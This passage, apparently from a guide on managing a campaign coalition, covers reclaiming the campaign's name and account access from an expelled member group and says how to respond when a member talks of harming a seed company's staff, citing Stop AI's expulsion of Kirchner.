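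4. **Take back the name and channels.** The campaign withdraws the licence to use its name, changes passwords, and removes the group from bank accounts, websites and shared lists. If it never secured those rights in writing, it faces a lawsuit, a negotiated payment or the expense of renaming itself and explaining the new name to every official it has met.

The first and last steps need attention while everyone is still friendly, because a group will usually sign a page about names and passwords without much thought when it joins, but will call a lawyer if it faces expulsion.

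The order changes if somebody may be in danger. Stop AI expelled Kirchner without a long series of warnings. If a member of one of the 20 groups talks about hurting the seed company's staff, the botanist should tell the police and the company the same day, even if she suspects he is only boasting. Her report may embarrass a harmless man and anger his friends, and the campaign should accept that risk in advance. A public statement can wait until the people at risk know, and it should leave out any detail that would help someone else carry out the threat.
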